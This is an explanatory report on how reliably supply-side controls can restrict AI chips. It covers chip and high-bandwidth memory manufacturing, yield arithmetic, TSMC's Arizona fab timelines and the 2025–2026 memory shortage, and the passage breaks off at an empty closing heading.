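# How Reliable Are Controls on AI Chip Supply? Fab Timelines and the Few Makers of High-Bandwidth Memory

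## How AI chips are made and where supply can be restricted

A supply-side chip control is a rule that restricts the making or sale of AI chips, their parts or the machines that make them. Rules on use, such as a limit on the size of a training run, instead apply to chips that somebody already has. The main example of a supply-side control is the series of US export restrictions on China that began in October 2022. According to *Where the Chips Fall*, a history by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, the US first blocked sales of the most advanced chips, then of the software and machinery for making them, and finally of that machinery's components.

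Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make the general case for governing AI through hardware in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Sellers can withhold chips because they are physical objects, whereas anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models. Large clusters of chips are hard to hide because they fill big buildings and draw a lot of power, and governments can count chips and add up their computing power. A few firms also dominate several steps of production, and supply controls depend mostly on this concentration. However, controls can reduce that concentration, because a country that cannot buy chips has a reason to build its own industry. Sastry and colleagues list that response among the risks, along with smuggling and other evasion.

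A government may want to deny chips to a rival or to slow AI everywhere, and these aims call for different rules. A ban on sales to China may not reduce the world's total supply, because chipmakers can sell the same chips to other buyers.

### From wafer to server

The word "chip" can mean either a single piece of silicon, called a die, or a finished device that contains several dies. For example, Nvidia's Blackwell combines two large logic dies, which do the calculations, with eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), according to the research group Epoch AI.

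Nvidia designs its logic dies but has them made by a foundry, a company that manufactures other firms' designs. For the most advanced dies, the foundry is nearly always TSMC of Taiwan. Its factories, or fabs, build circuits on round silicon wafers by repeatedly printing a pattern with light, etching it and depositing new material. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes and which it is not allowed to sell to China. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines can produce nearly as fine patterns by printing one layer in several passes, but this causes more defects and slows production. At this step, a government can restrict access to the lithography machines, their spare parts and servicing, or the design software, or it can limit which customers the foundry may accept.

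Memory chips come from a separate industry from logic chips. A logic die can do arithmetic far faster than ordinary memory can deliver the numbers, a gap that William Wulf and Sally McKee named the "memory wall" in 1994. This gap slows language models badly, because to produce each new word or piece of a word, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory again, along with a growing record of the conversation so far. Patel, Xie and Bennett conclude in *Scaling the Memory Wall* (2025) that memory bandwidth, rather than arithmetic, limits most of this work.

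HBM eases the problem by widening the connection. A stack of HBM3E, a recent generation, has more than a thousand wires to the logic die beside it. Ordinary circuit boards can't carry wires that dense, so the stack and the logic die sit on an interposer, a base layer with very fine wiring. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) puts HBM at half the production cost of an AI chip. Designers can use ordinary memory instead, but the chip will be slower on any task that reads memory heavily.

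An HBM stack starts as DRAM, the standard working memory of computers. The memory maker etches vertical holes through the silicon and fills them with copper to connect each die electrically to the ones above and below. It then grinds the wafers thin, adds tiny solder bumps, cuts out the dies, stacks 8 or 12 of them on a base die and bonds them together. The vertical connections take up room. Patel and colleagues calculate that one of SK Hynix's ordinary DRAM dies stores 85% more data per square millimetre than its HBM3, so each wafer that moves from DRAM to HBM yields fewer bits. Converting a working DRAM line is fairly quick, though, because it needs extra tools for the holes and bumps but no new building.

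SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make about 97% of HBM wafers. Freed, Pilz and colleagues (2026), in *High Bandwidth Memory*, note that manufacturing is concentrated in a handful of facilities in East Asia. Because HBM is a separate product until someone packages it with a logic die, a government can ban its sale without restricting other products, as the US did in December 2024. A government can also restrict the tools used to make HBM. According to Epoch AI, US controls cover the machines that fill the vertical holes with copper and some of those that etch them, but leave out most of the equipment for cutting, aligning and bonding dies.

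A commercial dispute in 2025 suggests how much power a toolmaker can have. The South Korean firm Hanmi held a near monopoly in the machines that bond HBM dies. When SK Hynix ordered from a competitor, Hanmi pulled its service engineers out of SK Hynix's fabs. Patel and colleagues judged that, without servicing, SK Hynix would have had to stop shipping its main products within months, if not weeks. A small order settled the dispute before that judgement could be tested, and other toolmakers have since rushed to improve their bonders. Still, if the judgement is right, a ban on servicing could take effect much faster than a ban on new machines.

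In packaging, an assembler mounts the logic dies and HBM stacks on the interposer and seals them into one device. TSMC also leads in this step, with a process called CoWoS. A government could restrict either packaging services or the equipment, but these controls would probably be less effective against China than controls on any other step. Epoch AI considers packaging one of China's strengths because Chinese firms such as JCET have packaged chips for the rest of the world for decades.

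Manufacturers test the dies on the wafer, then the finished stacks, then the whole package. A few suppliers, among them KLA of the United States, make the machines that measure whether stacked dies line up, and AI Frontiers proposes adding these machines to the controlled list. Chips that pass go into servers for data centres. Restricting the finished chip is the most direct control, and regulators don't need to know how the chip was made to apply it. However, customs officers then have to find small, valuable objects that many people want to smuggle.

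In its estimates of Chinese output, Epoch AI assumes that a finished chip comes out five months after a fab starts the wafer.

### From a decision to build to full output

The five-month delay applies to a fab that is already operating. A producer that has to build a fab first faces a much longer wait, which has five stages.

Before breaking ground on a fab, a chipmaker chooses a site, designs the plant, and gets approvals for water, power, emissions and hazardous chemicals. The approvals can take 12 to 18 months for a large fab in the United States, according to a 2017 report by presidential advisers cited in CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction*.

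Builders then put up the building's shell and fit it out with pipes, ducts and wiring. Inside, they build the cleanroom, a production floor kept at a steady temperature and humidity, with filtered air because a speck of dust can ruin a die.

During tool installation, crews place machines in the cleanroom and connect each one to power, gases, water and exhaust. A fab typically has 1,200 machines, according to Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works*. A single EUV machine arrives in 40 freight containers, on 20 trucks and three cargo planes (VerWey, 2021, *No Permits, No Fabs*).

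During qualification, engineers show that each tool, and then the full sequence of steps, produces dies that meet the specification. Customers also check samples. A fab may begin risk production during this stage, manufacturing before the process is fully qualified and accepting that some of the output may be unusable.

The last stage is the yield ramp, the months or years it takes to bring the line's yield (the share of dies that work) and output up to commercial levels.

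Most of a new fab's capital cost is tools. VerWey estimates that the shell accounts for 20 to 40% of the cost, while *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction*, from the fab builder Exyte, puts equipment at more than 80%. On either estimate, a firm can afford to build a shell and leave it empty until it wants the capacity, and Semiconductor Engineering's *Building Smarter, Better Fabs* reports that shells do sit unused in downturns. A producer with an empty shell has already finished the first two stages, but a ban on tools can still stop the fab.

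Published figures for how long a fab takes differ, partly because they measure different spans. VerWey found that 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020 took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to the start of production. That excludes permitting before construction and the ramp after production starts. The average was 584 days in Japan and 736 in the Americas, and in the United States it grew from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s. Exyte puts the time from permits and design to handover at 19 months in Taiwan and says it can take twice as long in the US.

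TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, told investors in April 2026 that a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to ramp up, with "no shortcuts" (TSMC, 2026). Wei was answering a question about a would-be competitor and had good reason to stress the difficulty, but VerWey's data support the building time. A total of three to five years is a reasonable working figure for a new site.

This timeline overstates how long a producer that already has fabs needs to increase output. In the same call, TSMC described converting tools from its 5-nanometre process to its 3-nanometre process to get more output sooner, and memory makers can convert DRAM lines to HBM. VerWey's sample excludes expansions of existing fabs. The long timeline therefore affects newcomers most.

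### Why yield matters so much

The usual measure of a fab's capacity is wafer starts per month, the number of wafers it begins to process each month. This is a poor measure of chip output unless the yield, the share of chips that work, is also known.

The simplest model assumes that defects fall on a wafer at random, like raindrops on paving stones. If a die has area A and the wafer has D defects per unit of area, the die catches A × D defects on average, and the chance that it catches none is

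Y = exp(−A × D)

At a density of 0.3 defects per square centimetre, the yield is about 14% for a 665 mm² die and about 30% for a 400 mm² die. Yield is lowest for the largest die that a lithography machine can print, which is roughly 850 mm². Designers using a poor process therefore have a strong reason to choose smaller dies, as Huawei has done.

| Die area | Yield at 0.3 defects per cm² | Yield at 0.1 defects per cm² |
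|---|---|---|
| 400 mm² | 30% | 67% |
| 665 mm² | 14% | 51% |
| 850 mm² | 8% | 43% |

As the table shows, a fab that cuts its defect density from 0.3 to 0.1 during a yield ramp gets almost four times as many good 665 mm² dies from the same number of wafers, without buying more machines.

These are illustrations. Fabs guard their defect densities, and 0.3 is a round number, though not a wild one: Epoch AI assumes a 70% yield for a 137 mm² phone chip made in China, which works out at about 0.26. Real defects also tend to cluster, so that several land on one die and spare its neighbours. The formula in *Chiplet Actuary* (2022), a cost model for devices with several dies, allows for this:

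Y = (1 + A × D / c)^(−c)

Here a lower c means that defects are more clustered. With c set at 3, the 665 mm² die yields 22% instead of 14%. Makers raise the usable yield further by building spare rows into DRAM and selling logic dies with the faulty parts switched off.

The yield of a memory stack falls with each added layer, because one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If each layer is added successfully with probability p, a stack of n layers works with probability pⁿ. At a 98% success rate per layer, about 78% of 12-layer stacks work. At 95%, about 54% do, so a drop of three percentage points per layer reduces output by almost a third.

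Patel and colleagues use the same multiplication but call it overly simplified, because small flaws that are harmless in one layer can add up to a failure higher in the stack. The toolmaker Applied Materials, in *Tackling Key HBM and Advanced Packaging Bottlenecks for the AI Era*, says that HBM dies also warp easily because they are about one twenty-fifth as thick as conventional DRAM. A newcomer to HBM has to solve these problems in addition to the usual ones of making DRAM.

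Packaging lowers yield further because every stack in a package must work. Suppose an assembler mounted eight untested stacks on each package, and 78% of stacks worked. Only 14% of packages would have eight good stacks, and each failed package would waste two expensive logic dies. Manufacturers therefore test stacks before mounting them, but the mounting itself can still fail. *CATCH* (2025), another cost model, assigns a chance of failure to every electrical connection and to the alignment of every die. If each connection succeeds 99.999% of the time and each stack has a thousand connections, all the connections for eight stacks will work in about 92% of packages.

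### Stock, flow and two tests

Everything so far concerns the flow of chips, the number that factories make in a year. An AI company's capabilities depend on the installed stock, which is all the chips already made and still working. Because chips differ so much in power, analysts often measure both in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, equal to 23 million H100-equivalents, and that annual shipments will roughly double each year to nearly 100 million H100-equivalents by 2028.

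If chip output has doubled every year, the latest year's production makes up half of all the chips in existence. If that production is one unit, the stock is two. Without controls, continued doubling would bring the stock to four units after one year and eight after two. If every fab in the world stopped at once, the stock would stay at two units, which after one year would be half of what it would otherwise have been. If governments only froze output at its present level, the stock would reach three units after one year and four after two. Neither rule removes chips that are already running, so the stock shrinks only as hardware fails or its owners retire it.

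A ban on starting new wafers would also allow wafers already in production to be finished. At Nvidia's average rate for 2026 and a lag of five months, those wafers would yield more than 9 million H100-equivalents.

Controls as different as a ban on a machine and a treaty can be compared by their timing and duration. Timing is how long a control takes to change the number of usable chips. Duration is how long that change lasts before stockpiles, substitutes, new producers or politics undo it.

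The production chain suggests a tradeoff between how quickly a control reduces supply and how hard it is to get around. A ban on finished chips can reduce supply within weeks, but smugglers can start undoing it just as soon. A ban on HBM has an effect once the buyer has used up its stockpile. A ban on lithography machines may have no visible effect for years, because existing fabs keep running on the machines they have, but the target then needs its own industry to replace the machines it can no longer buy.

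How soon a control takes effect also depends on its aim. When a government wants to deny chips to a rival, the timing depends on the rival's existing stock, and the three to five years it takes to build a fab work in the government's favour. When the aim is to slow AI everywhere, the timing depends on the world's stock. Long building times then help little at first, because the control has to stop fabs that already exist, and it lasts only as long as every country with fabs agrees to keep them idle.

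## TSMC's first Arizona fab, from announcement to volume production

TSMC took about four and a half years from announcing a fab in Phoenix, Arizona, to making chips there in volume. The case is a useful check on the working figure of three to five years because TSMC and the press dated most of the stages as they happened. It is also a favourable case, since TSMC had more experience than any other builder, was already running the process in Taiwan, and nobody was withholding tools.

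### The chronology

TSMC (2020) announced the fab on 15 May 2020. It would use the company's 5-nanometre process, have capacity for 20,000 wafers a month and cost about $12 billion up to 2029. TSMC planned to begin construction in 2021 and production in 2024.

Construction began in April 2021, eleven months after the announcement, and was behind schedule within a year. In early 2022 Data Center Dynamics, citing Nikkei Asia, reported that a labour shortage, Covid-19 outbreaks and trouble with construction licences had delayed the project by three to six months. TSMC had planned to start moving in tools in September 2022 but now expected to start in February or March 2023. The first tools arrived in December 2022, about three months later than originally planned. President Biden and the heads of Apple and Nvidia attended a ceremony to mark their arrival. TSMC (2022) still promised production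 in 2024, now with N4, an improved version of the 5-nanometre process, and said it had begun building a second fab on the site.

The more serious delay came during tool installation. In July 2023 Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told investors that Arizona had too few workers with the skills to install fab equipment, and that production would slip to 2025. Equipping a cleanroom normally takes about a year, according to *TSMC Delays Arizona Fab Deployment to 2025, Citing Shortage of Skilled Workers* (Shilov, 2023). TSMC sent experienced technicians from Taiwan to help with the installation and train local workers.

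Labour unions disputed Liu's explanation, calling the skills shortage an excuse to hire cheaper foreign workers, Quartz reported. Union representatives said that at least 50 electricians had left after a cut in incentive pay. A former supervisor blamed disorganised managers who did not know American safety codes. These accounts are compatible with Liu's, since the departures would have added to a shortage of electricians. All sides attributed the trouble to people and management rather than to late or faulty machines. By January 2024 TSMC had signed an agreement with Arizona's building trades council.

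The fab then beat its revised date. TSMC's annual report for 2023 still gave the first half of 2025, but volume production began in the fourth quarter of 2024, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Arizona project proceeds well but faces water, labor challenges* (2026). Shilov says that TSMC had originally expected to be operating by early 2024, which would make the fab most of a year late, but Gordon (2023), writing in Fortune, gives the earlier target as late 2024, which would make it on time. Either way, the fab opened in the year TSMC had named in 2020, so a plan made more than four years ahead was roughly right despite a pandemic and a labour dispute.

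TSMC's first Arizona fab took 42 to 44 months, or about 1,300 days, to go from the start of construction to volume production. VerWey's average for American fabs of the 2010s was 918 days, but that count stops at the start of production, which comes before volume production.

On yield, TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, said in a July 2026 interview that the fab was doing "as good as" the flagship in Taiwan (The Korea Times, *TSMC expects 'strong, multi-year' demand for AI chips*, 2026). TSMC has an interest in that claim, and Huang gave no number. However, Focus Taiwan reports that the Arizona site made a $514 million profit in 2025, its first full year of mass production, which would be surprising if many of its dies were failing.

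### Which delays policy can shorten

Exyte, the fab builder behind the 19-month figure for Taiwan cited earlier, has compared fab timelines in four regions. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* splits each region's total into the months before construction starts and the months of construction.

| Region | Before construction | Construction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
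| Taiwan | 6 months | 13 months | 19 months |
| Singapore and Malaysia | 7 months | 16 months | 23 months |
| Europe | 10 months | 24 months | 34 months |
| United States | 14 months | 24 months | 38 months |

According to Semiconductor Digest, the time to build a fab runs from permitting and design until the fab can start making wafers, so it excludes the yield ramp. A fab takes 19 months longer in the United States than in Taiwan, with eight of those months before construction and eleven during it. A fab in Europe takes four months less than one in the United States, entirely because permitting and design are faster.

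Regulation accounts for most of the eight months. Permits can delay even a builder that has money and a site. TSMC started work on its third Arizona fab within hours of getting the permit in 2025, according to Wccftech's *TSMC Starts Building US Chip Factory Within Hours Of Receiving Permit*.

The eleven months have more to do with labour. Taiwanese crews work around the clock, unlike American crews, and have more practice. Herbert Blaschitz, the Exyte executive who presented the comparison, said that Taiwanese drawings leave out half the detail found in Western ones because the crews build fabs every day and don't need it. Before the current boom, nobody in the United States had built fabs on a large scale for more than 20 years, according to McKinsey's *Semiconductor fabs*. A government can pay for training and grant visas, but it can't quickly create crews with as much practice as Taiwan's.

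On Exyte's American timetable, a project announced in May 2020 should have been ready for wafers in July 2023, the month Liu announced the delay. Volume production began 15 to 17 months later. If policy had closed the entire 19-month gap between the United States and Taiwan, the fab would still have taken about 35 months from announcement to volume production, instead of about 54. Nineteen months is a generous estimate of what faster permits and construction could have saved, because TSMC broke ground in less time than Exyte's American average.

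Some of the remaining 35 months were also avoidable. The first fab took 22 to 24 months to go from its first tools to volume production, and TSMC plans to do this in less than a year at the second fab. If that plan holds, inexperienced installers and other problems of a new site delayed the first fab by about a year. Better training or quicker visas might have shortened that delay. Subtracting it leaves roughly two years, though the stages may overlap. That is close to the two years TSMC typically needs to set up a fab in Asia, according to Taiwan News.

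Much of the remaining time goes to getting tools and making them work together. Toolmakers build to orders that chipmakers place long in advance. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Huang said the company expected no bottleneck because it plans capacity with its suppliers well ahead. An analyst on the same call mentioned that ASML had just announced an expansion of EUV capacity for 2028. A chipmaker that decides today to build a fab therefore has to compete for machines with firms that planned years ago. Connecting the tools once they arrive is also a large job. Semiconductor Digest reports that a very large fab can hold about 2,000 tools, with an average of 50 connections each.

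Improving yield also takes time, and spending more can't easily speed it up. Engineers find a defect, change a step, run more wafers and measure the result. A larger budget pays for more wafers and experiments at once, but each wafer still has to go through the remaining steps before anyone knows whether the change worked.

TSMC avoided most of this learning in Arizona by copying a process from Taiwan. Huang said that the company has to ramp up its newest processes in Taiwan, where production staff can work closely with researchers, and considers moving them abroad only when they are stable. Arizona's good yield is therefore evidence that a firm can move a process it has mastered to another country, but weak evidence of how soon a newcomer could master one. On the July 2026 call, TSMC's current chairman, C.C. Wei, said that developing a new process, building capacity for it and ramping it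 up takes five to seven years.

### Whether the later fabs are going faster

The first fab may have been slow because everything about it was new, in which case an experienced builder adding to an existing site could be much faster. The second and third Arizona fabs provide a partial test of this.

| | First fab | Second fab | Third fab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | 4-nanometre | 3-nanometre | 2-nanometre |
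| Construction starts | April 2021 | By December 2022 | April 2025 |
| Tools start to arrive | December 2022 | October 2026 | September 2027 (planned) |
| Volume production | Fourth quarter of 2024 | Third quarter of 2027 (planned) | 2028 at the earliest |
| From construction to tools | 20 months | At least 46 months | 29 months |
| From tools to volume | 22 to 24 months | 9 to 11 months | Not yet known |

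Experience seems to help most with tool installation. UDN's *魏哲家：台積電亞利桑那州第二座晶圓廠 2027年第3季量產進度優預期* reports Wei's statement of 15 October 2026 that crews were moving tools into the second fab and that volume production would begin in the third quarter of 2027. The first fab took more than twice as long to get from tool installation to volume production. Hartware's *TSMCs 3-nm-Produktion in Arizona startet früher als geplant* (2026), citing Taiwan's Commercial Times, likewise reports that TSMC has cut the time to set up a fab abroad from about six quarters to four or five. The article does not define this period, but only the time from tool installation to production is short enough to fit.

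The second fab has been much slower overall than the first. In December 2022 TSMC promised production there in 2026. In January 2024 it changed this to 2027 or 2028, and later that year to 2028. Then demand for AI chips surged, American customers pressed for an earlier date, and TSMC moved the start up to 2027. Reports that the fab is ahead of schedule are correct by the 2024 schedule, but it is still about a year behind the original one from 2022.

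This slip had different causes from the delay at the first fab. Asked about the second fab in January 2024, Liu said that the choice of technology depended partly on how much the US government would pay, and that customer demand determines when an overseas fab gets its tools, according to a transcript published by Insider Monkey. TSMC had finished the building by July 2025, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Accelerates 2nd Arizona Fab Production; Ramp-Up Schedules for Japan, Germany Undisclosed* (2025), but tools did not go in for another 15 months. Some of that time was probably spent preparing the cleanroom. The rest looks like a commercial decision about when the capacity would be profitable.

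The third fab is a better test, because TSMC has wanted it quickly from the start. Even so, the company plans to take 29 months from breaking ground to moving in tools, compared with 20 at the first fab, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026). If the third fab then gets from tools to volume production as fast as TSMC expects the second to, it will do so in the summer of 2028, 38 to 40 months after construction began. That is only a few months faster than the first fab. The third fab's newer process may account for some of the time, but the site also has limits that experience does not remove. Huang named the number of construction workers and the infrastructure available, and Focus Taiwan's report adds water, power, environmental rules and visas.

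The objection holds for the stage after the tools arrive, when an experienced builder may save about a year, but it is mostly wrong about the total time, which is still more than three years from breaking ground in Arizona. A builder saves the most time when it already has a finished building to put tools in. A government worried about future supply could therefore pay firms to put up shells early and leave them empty.

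TSMC has begun preparing the ground for a fourth fab, and President Trump attended a groundbreaking for the site's fifth phase on 4 December 2026. The company now plans to spend $265 billion in Arizona on ten fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase*. Wei said in July that he had a plan for the latest $100 billion of that spending but no firm schedule, because progress would depend on the market and on customers.

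### What the timeline means for controls

A country that loses its supply of advanced chips can't restore it quickly by spending money. TSMC had money, a site, political support and a working process, and it still needed four and a half years to open a fab of modest size. Shilov estimates that the fab's planned output of 20,000 wafers a month is about a fifth of the capacity of one of TSMC's largest fabs in Taiwan. Subsidies can affect whether and where a firm builds, but they did little to speed up this fab. The US government finalised its award of up to $6.6 billion for the site in November 2024, when the first fab was starting volume production or about to.

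Blaschitz ranks China close behind Taiwan in the efficiency of its fab construction, so a Chinese chipmaker can probably put up a building far faster than TSMC did in Phoenix. It would lose time on tools and yield instead, because American export controls cover many of the tools and a Chinese firm can't copy a mature process from a sister fab in Taiwan. Controls on tools therefore add to the part of the timeline that money and government effort shorten least. An estimate of China's delay that starts from American construction times would be wrong about both its length and its cause.

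The slow pace also constrains the country that imposes a control. If the US government wanted a secure domestic supply before adopting a measure that might lead China to retaliate against Taiwan's chip industry, it would have to start about five years ahead, which is longer than a presidential term. The Arizona project began in Trump's first term and reached volume production under Biden. It is still far from complete in Trump's second term, with one fab in volume production more than six years after the announcement.

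TSMC's first Arizona fab does not yet give the United States an independent supply of AI chips. In July 2026 it made some of the first American dies for Nvidia's GB300, a current AI chip, but they still had to be flown to Taiwan for packaging, according to *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* (Saleem, 2026). TSMC was then only doing preparatory work on the site's first advanced packaging plant. A finished chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which comes mostly from South Korea.

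US fabs also tend to use older technology than Taiwan's. When Arizona began making 4-nanometre chips in volume, Taiwan had been making 3-nanometre chips for about two years. Arizona is due to begin 3-nanometre production in the third quarter of 2027. By then Taiwan will have been making 2-nanometre chips for almost two years, based on the start date in TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). When TSMC has finished all its announced fabs, Arizona will hold only about 30% of the company's capacity at 2 nanometres and below, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona*.

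A government preparing a control also has less say over the schedule than its subsidies might suggest, because TSMC speeds up or slows down its Arizona fabs according to customer demand. A control that cut sales of AI chips would weaken the demand that is now speeding up the schedule, and could delay the capacity meant to make the control safe.

The Arizona dates also give a rough idea of how long a ban on new fabs would take to slow AI everywhere. If governments had banned all groundbreaking in December 2026 but let builders finish fabs already under construction, the second and third Arizona fabs would still open. At this site's pace, the ban would not reduce output there until about 2030, when the first of the cancelled fabs would have started volume production.

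## The memory shortage of 2025 and 2026

Chips from Arizona, like those from Taiwan, need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and since 2025 the makers of HBM have not been able to meet demand. No government caused this shortage. It is a good test of how fast HBM supply can grow, because the makers have had a strong incentive to expand.

SK hynix (2026) reported an operating profit of 83 trillion won, about $62 billion, for the third quarter of 2026, with a margin of 80%. Worldwide DRAM revenue was nearly $200 billion that quarter, up 369% from a year earlier, according to Counterpoint Research figures in IT之家's *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元* (2026). Shipments grew by only about 4% from the previous quarter. These growth rates cover different periods, but Counterpoint's analysts also attribute the boom much more to higher prices than to higher volumes.

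### Why there are only three makers

In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50% of the HBM market, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.

| Share of HBM market | SK Hynix | Samsung | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | 64% | 15% | 21% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 56% | 23% | 21% |
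| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 57% | 22% | 21% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 58% | 21% | 21% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 50% | 33% | 18% |

Samsung more than doubled its share in a year, and MS Hwang, a research director at Counterpoint, thinks it could lead the market in 2027. No fourth firm appears in the figures, although China's CXMT makes ordinary DRAM in quantity. It took 9% of DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). Export controls hold CXMT back, but a newcomer from any country would face high barriers.

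One barrier is money. A new memory fab costs $15 billion to $20 billion and takes several years to start operating, according to CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem*. An HBM maker also needs packaging lines. According to The Korea Times' *Samsung Electronics breaks ground on new HBM packaging facility in Asan* (2026), Samsung broke ground on new lines at its Onyang campus in November 2026 and is spending 46 trillion won (about $35 billion) on them, including 40 trillion won on equipment.

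Past price collapses make firms reluctant to commit that much. In *Wall Street thinks memory is AI’s golden ticket* (Roytburg, 2026), Willy Shih of Harvard Business School, who has followed the industry since the 1980s, says that makers usually race to add capacity when prices are high, the capacity arrives all at once, and prices crash. In early 2023 the industry had 31 weeks of memory in inventory, according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider*. Earlier downturns drove Qimonda of Germany into insolvency in 2009 and Elpida of Japan in 2012, after which Micron bought Elpida. The surviving makers are cautious, and even in 2025 Samsung told investors that it would put long-term profitability ahead of rapid expansion, according to PC Gamer's *To meet 'tremendous and humongous demand' from AI customers*.

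Stacking is difficult even for a firm that can afford the equipment and knows the methods. Patel and colleagues note that MR-MUF, which melts the solder joints of a whole stack at once and then fills the gaps with resin, was once a niche technique but is now common knowledge in the industry. A newcomer still has to make many small adjustments to the process to get a good yield.

Finally, customers have to approve the product. Buyers of ordinary DRAM can often replace one maker's chips with another's, since both follow the same standard. An HBM stack shares a package with expensive logic dies, so the chip designer first tests each maker's stacks with its own processor. Patel and colleagues expect Nvidia to account for most HBM demand in 2027, so a maker that fails Nvidia's tests would lose access to most of the market.

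### Samsung's delay with HBM3E

Samsung's experience suggests how long approval can take. SK Hynix announced in March 2024 that it had begun volume production of HBM3E. Samsung had some of the largest DRAM capacity in the world, but reports that AMD had adopted its HBM3E emerged only in the second quarter of 2025. Reports that Samsung had won Nvidia as a customer followed in the third quarter, according to Wccftech's *The Tables Are Turning for Samsung in the HBM Market*. That puts Samsung roughly a year and a half behind SK Hynix. Its share of HBM sales fell from 40% to 22% in the year to the third quarter of 2025.

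The delay was partly specific to Nvidia. Asia Business Daily reported that by October 2025 Samsung was almost the only supplier of 12-layer HBM3E to AMD, so its stacks seem to have met AMD's standards before they met Nvidia's.

Requirements also rise with each generation. The industry standard for HBM4, published in April 2025, covers speeds of up to a little over 12 gigabits per second on each connection. Nvidia was soon aiming for 13 or more for its next chip, Rubin, as were the makers of some competing chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *HBM4 mass production delayed as Nvidia pushes memory specs higher*. Samsung originally expected to have HBM4 in 2025 but later aimed to qualify it for high volumes in the second quarter of 2026.

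Samsung recovered quickly once customers accepted its product, presumably because it already had the fabs. Its market share rose from 21% to 33% in a single quarter of 2026. A newcomer would have to build fabs, learn to make DRAM and win customers' approval, which would probably take at least a year and a half.

However, Samsung was trying to satisfy Nvidia, the most demanding customer in the industry. A Chinese memory maker whose customers cannot buy HBM from anyone else could sell them slower or hotter stacks that Nvidia would reject. Samsung's delay is therefore better evidence of how long it takes to catch up with the leaders than of how long it takes to produce usable HBM.

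### How fast the makers are expanding

The table gives the main projects that could add to HBM supply this decade. Dates after November 2026 are the companies' plans.

| Site | Building starts | First cleanroom or wafers | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix M15X, Cheongju | About late 2023 | First tools October 2025; first wafers due February 2026 | Full capacity by the end of 2026 |
| SK Hynix Yongin, first fab | February 2025 | First cleanroom February 2027 | Full-scale operation from 2027 |
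| SK Hynix Yongin, second fab | Not yet announced | First cleanroom June 2029 | After 2029 |
| Samsung Pyeongtaek, fourth fab (P4) | Built | Some lines running | Samsung is adding tools |
| Samsung Pyeongtaek, fifth fab (P5) | Resumed November 2025 | By 2028 | Full-scale operation in 2028 |
| Micron Idaho, two fabs | First fab September 2022 | 2027 at the earliest | 2027 to 2028 |

M15X is the best guide to how fast an established maker can bring a new fab to full capacity. SK Hynix built it near an existing fab to make DRAM for HBM. In October 2025 the company said it had opened M15X early, after two years of construction, and was moving in the first equipment, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix: "HBM Supply Shortage to Continue Through 2027"*. If M15X reaches full capacity by the end of 2026 as planned, it will have taken about 14 months from its first tools, compared with 22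 to 24 months at TSMC's first Arizona fab. The whole project would then have taken about three years, the short end of the working figure of three to five years.

Record prices did little to speed up M15X. Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix "Increased Infrastructure Investment Next Year"* reported in October 2024 that SK Hynix had already forecast that the fab would add to DRAM output from 2026.

Memory makers have responded to the shortage by moving distant dates forward much more than near ones. SK Hynix brought the schedule for its entire Yongin cluster forward by 12 years, according to *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years* (Wang, 2026). Samsung moved its first Yongin fab forward by one to two years. *Samsung Electronics to bring forward opening of 1st Yongin chip plant* (The Korea Times, 2026) gives the new date as 2029. Samsung also moved its Onyang packaging lines forward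 by one year, to June 2028. Yet SK Hynix gained only three months on the first Yongin cleanroom, which it now plans to finish in February 2027. By the time a shortage is obvious, the fabs that could relieve it soonest are already under construction, and their owners can't speed them up much.

Samsung plans to make its P5 fab a centre for HBM and DRAM and then build a copy of it, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *P5, M17, Y2*. Micron has received more than $6 billion in federal awards for its fabs in Idaho and one in New York. It makes less than 2% of its memory in the United States, according to CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*.

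SK Hynix is also hedging. In October 2026 it said it would build the shells of its new fabs sooner but open the cleanrooms in stages, according to 정 and 황 (2026), in *[IR] SK하닉 "신규 팹 건설 일정 앞당겨…클린룸, 단계별 오픈"*. Building the shells early is a fairly cheap way to prepare for demand that may not arrive.

HBM output will still grow before most of these fabs open. The market research firm TrendForce expects shipments, measured in bits, to rise by 50 to 60% in 2027 (*DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027*, 2026). Epoch AI expects the total computing power of the chips Nvidia ships to roughly double each year. If both forecasts are right, and Nvidia's share of HBM stays about the same, its chips will have less memory for each unit of computing power.

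### Shortage until 2030 or glut by 2028

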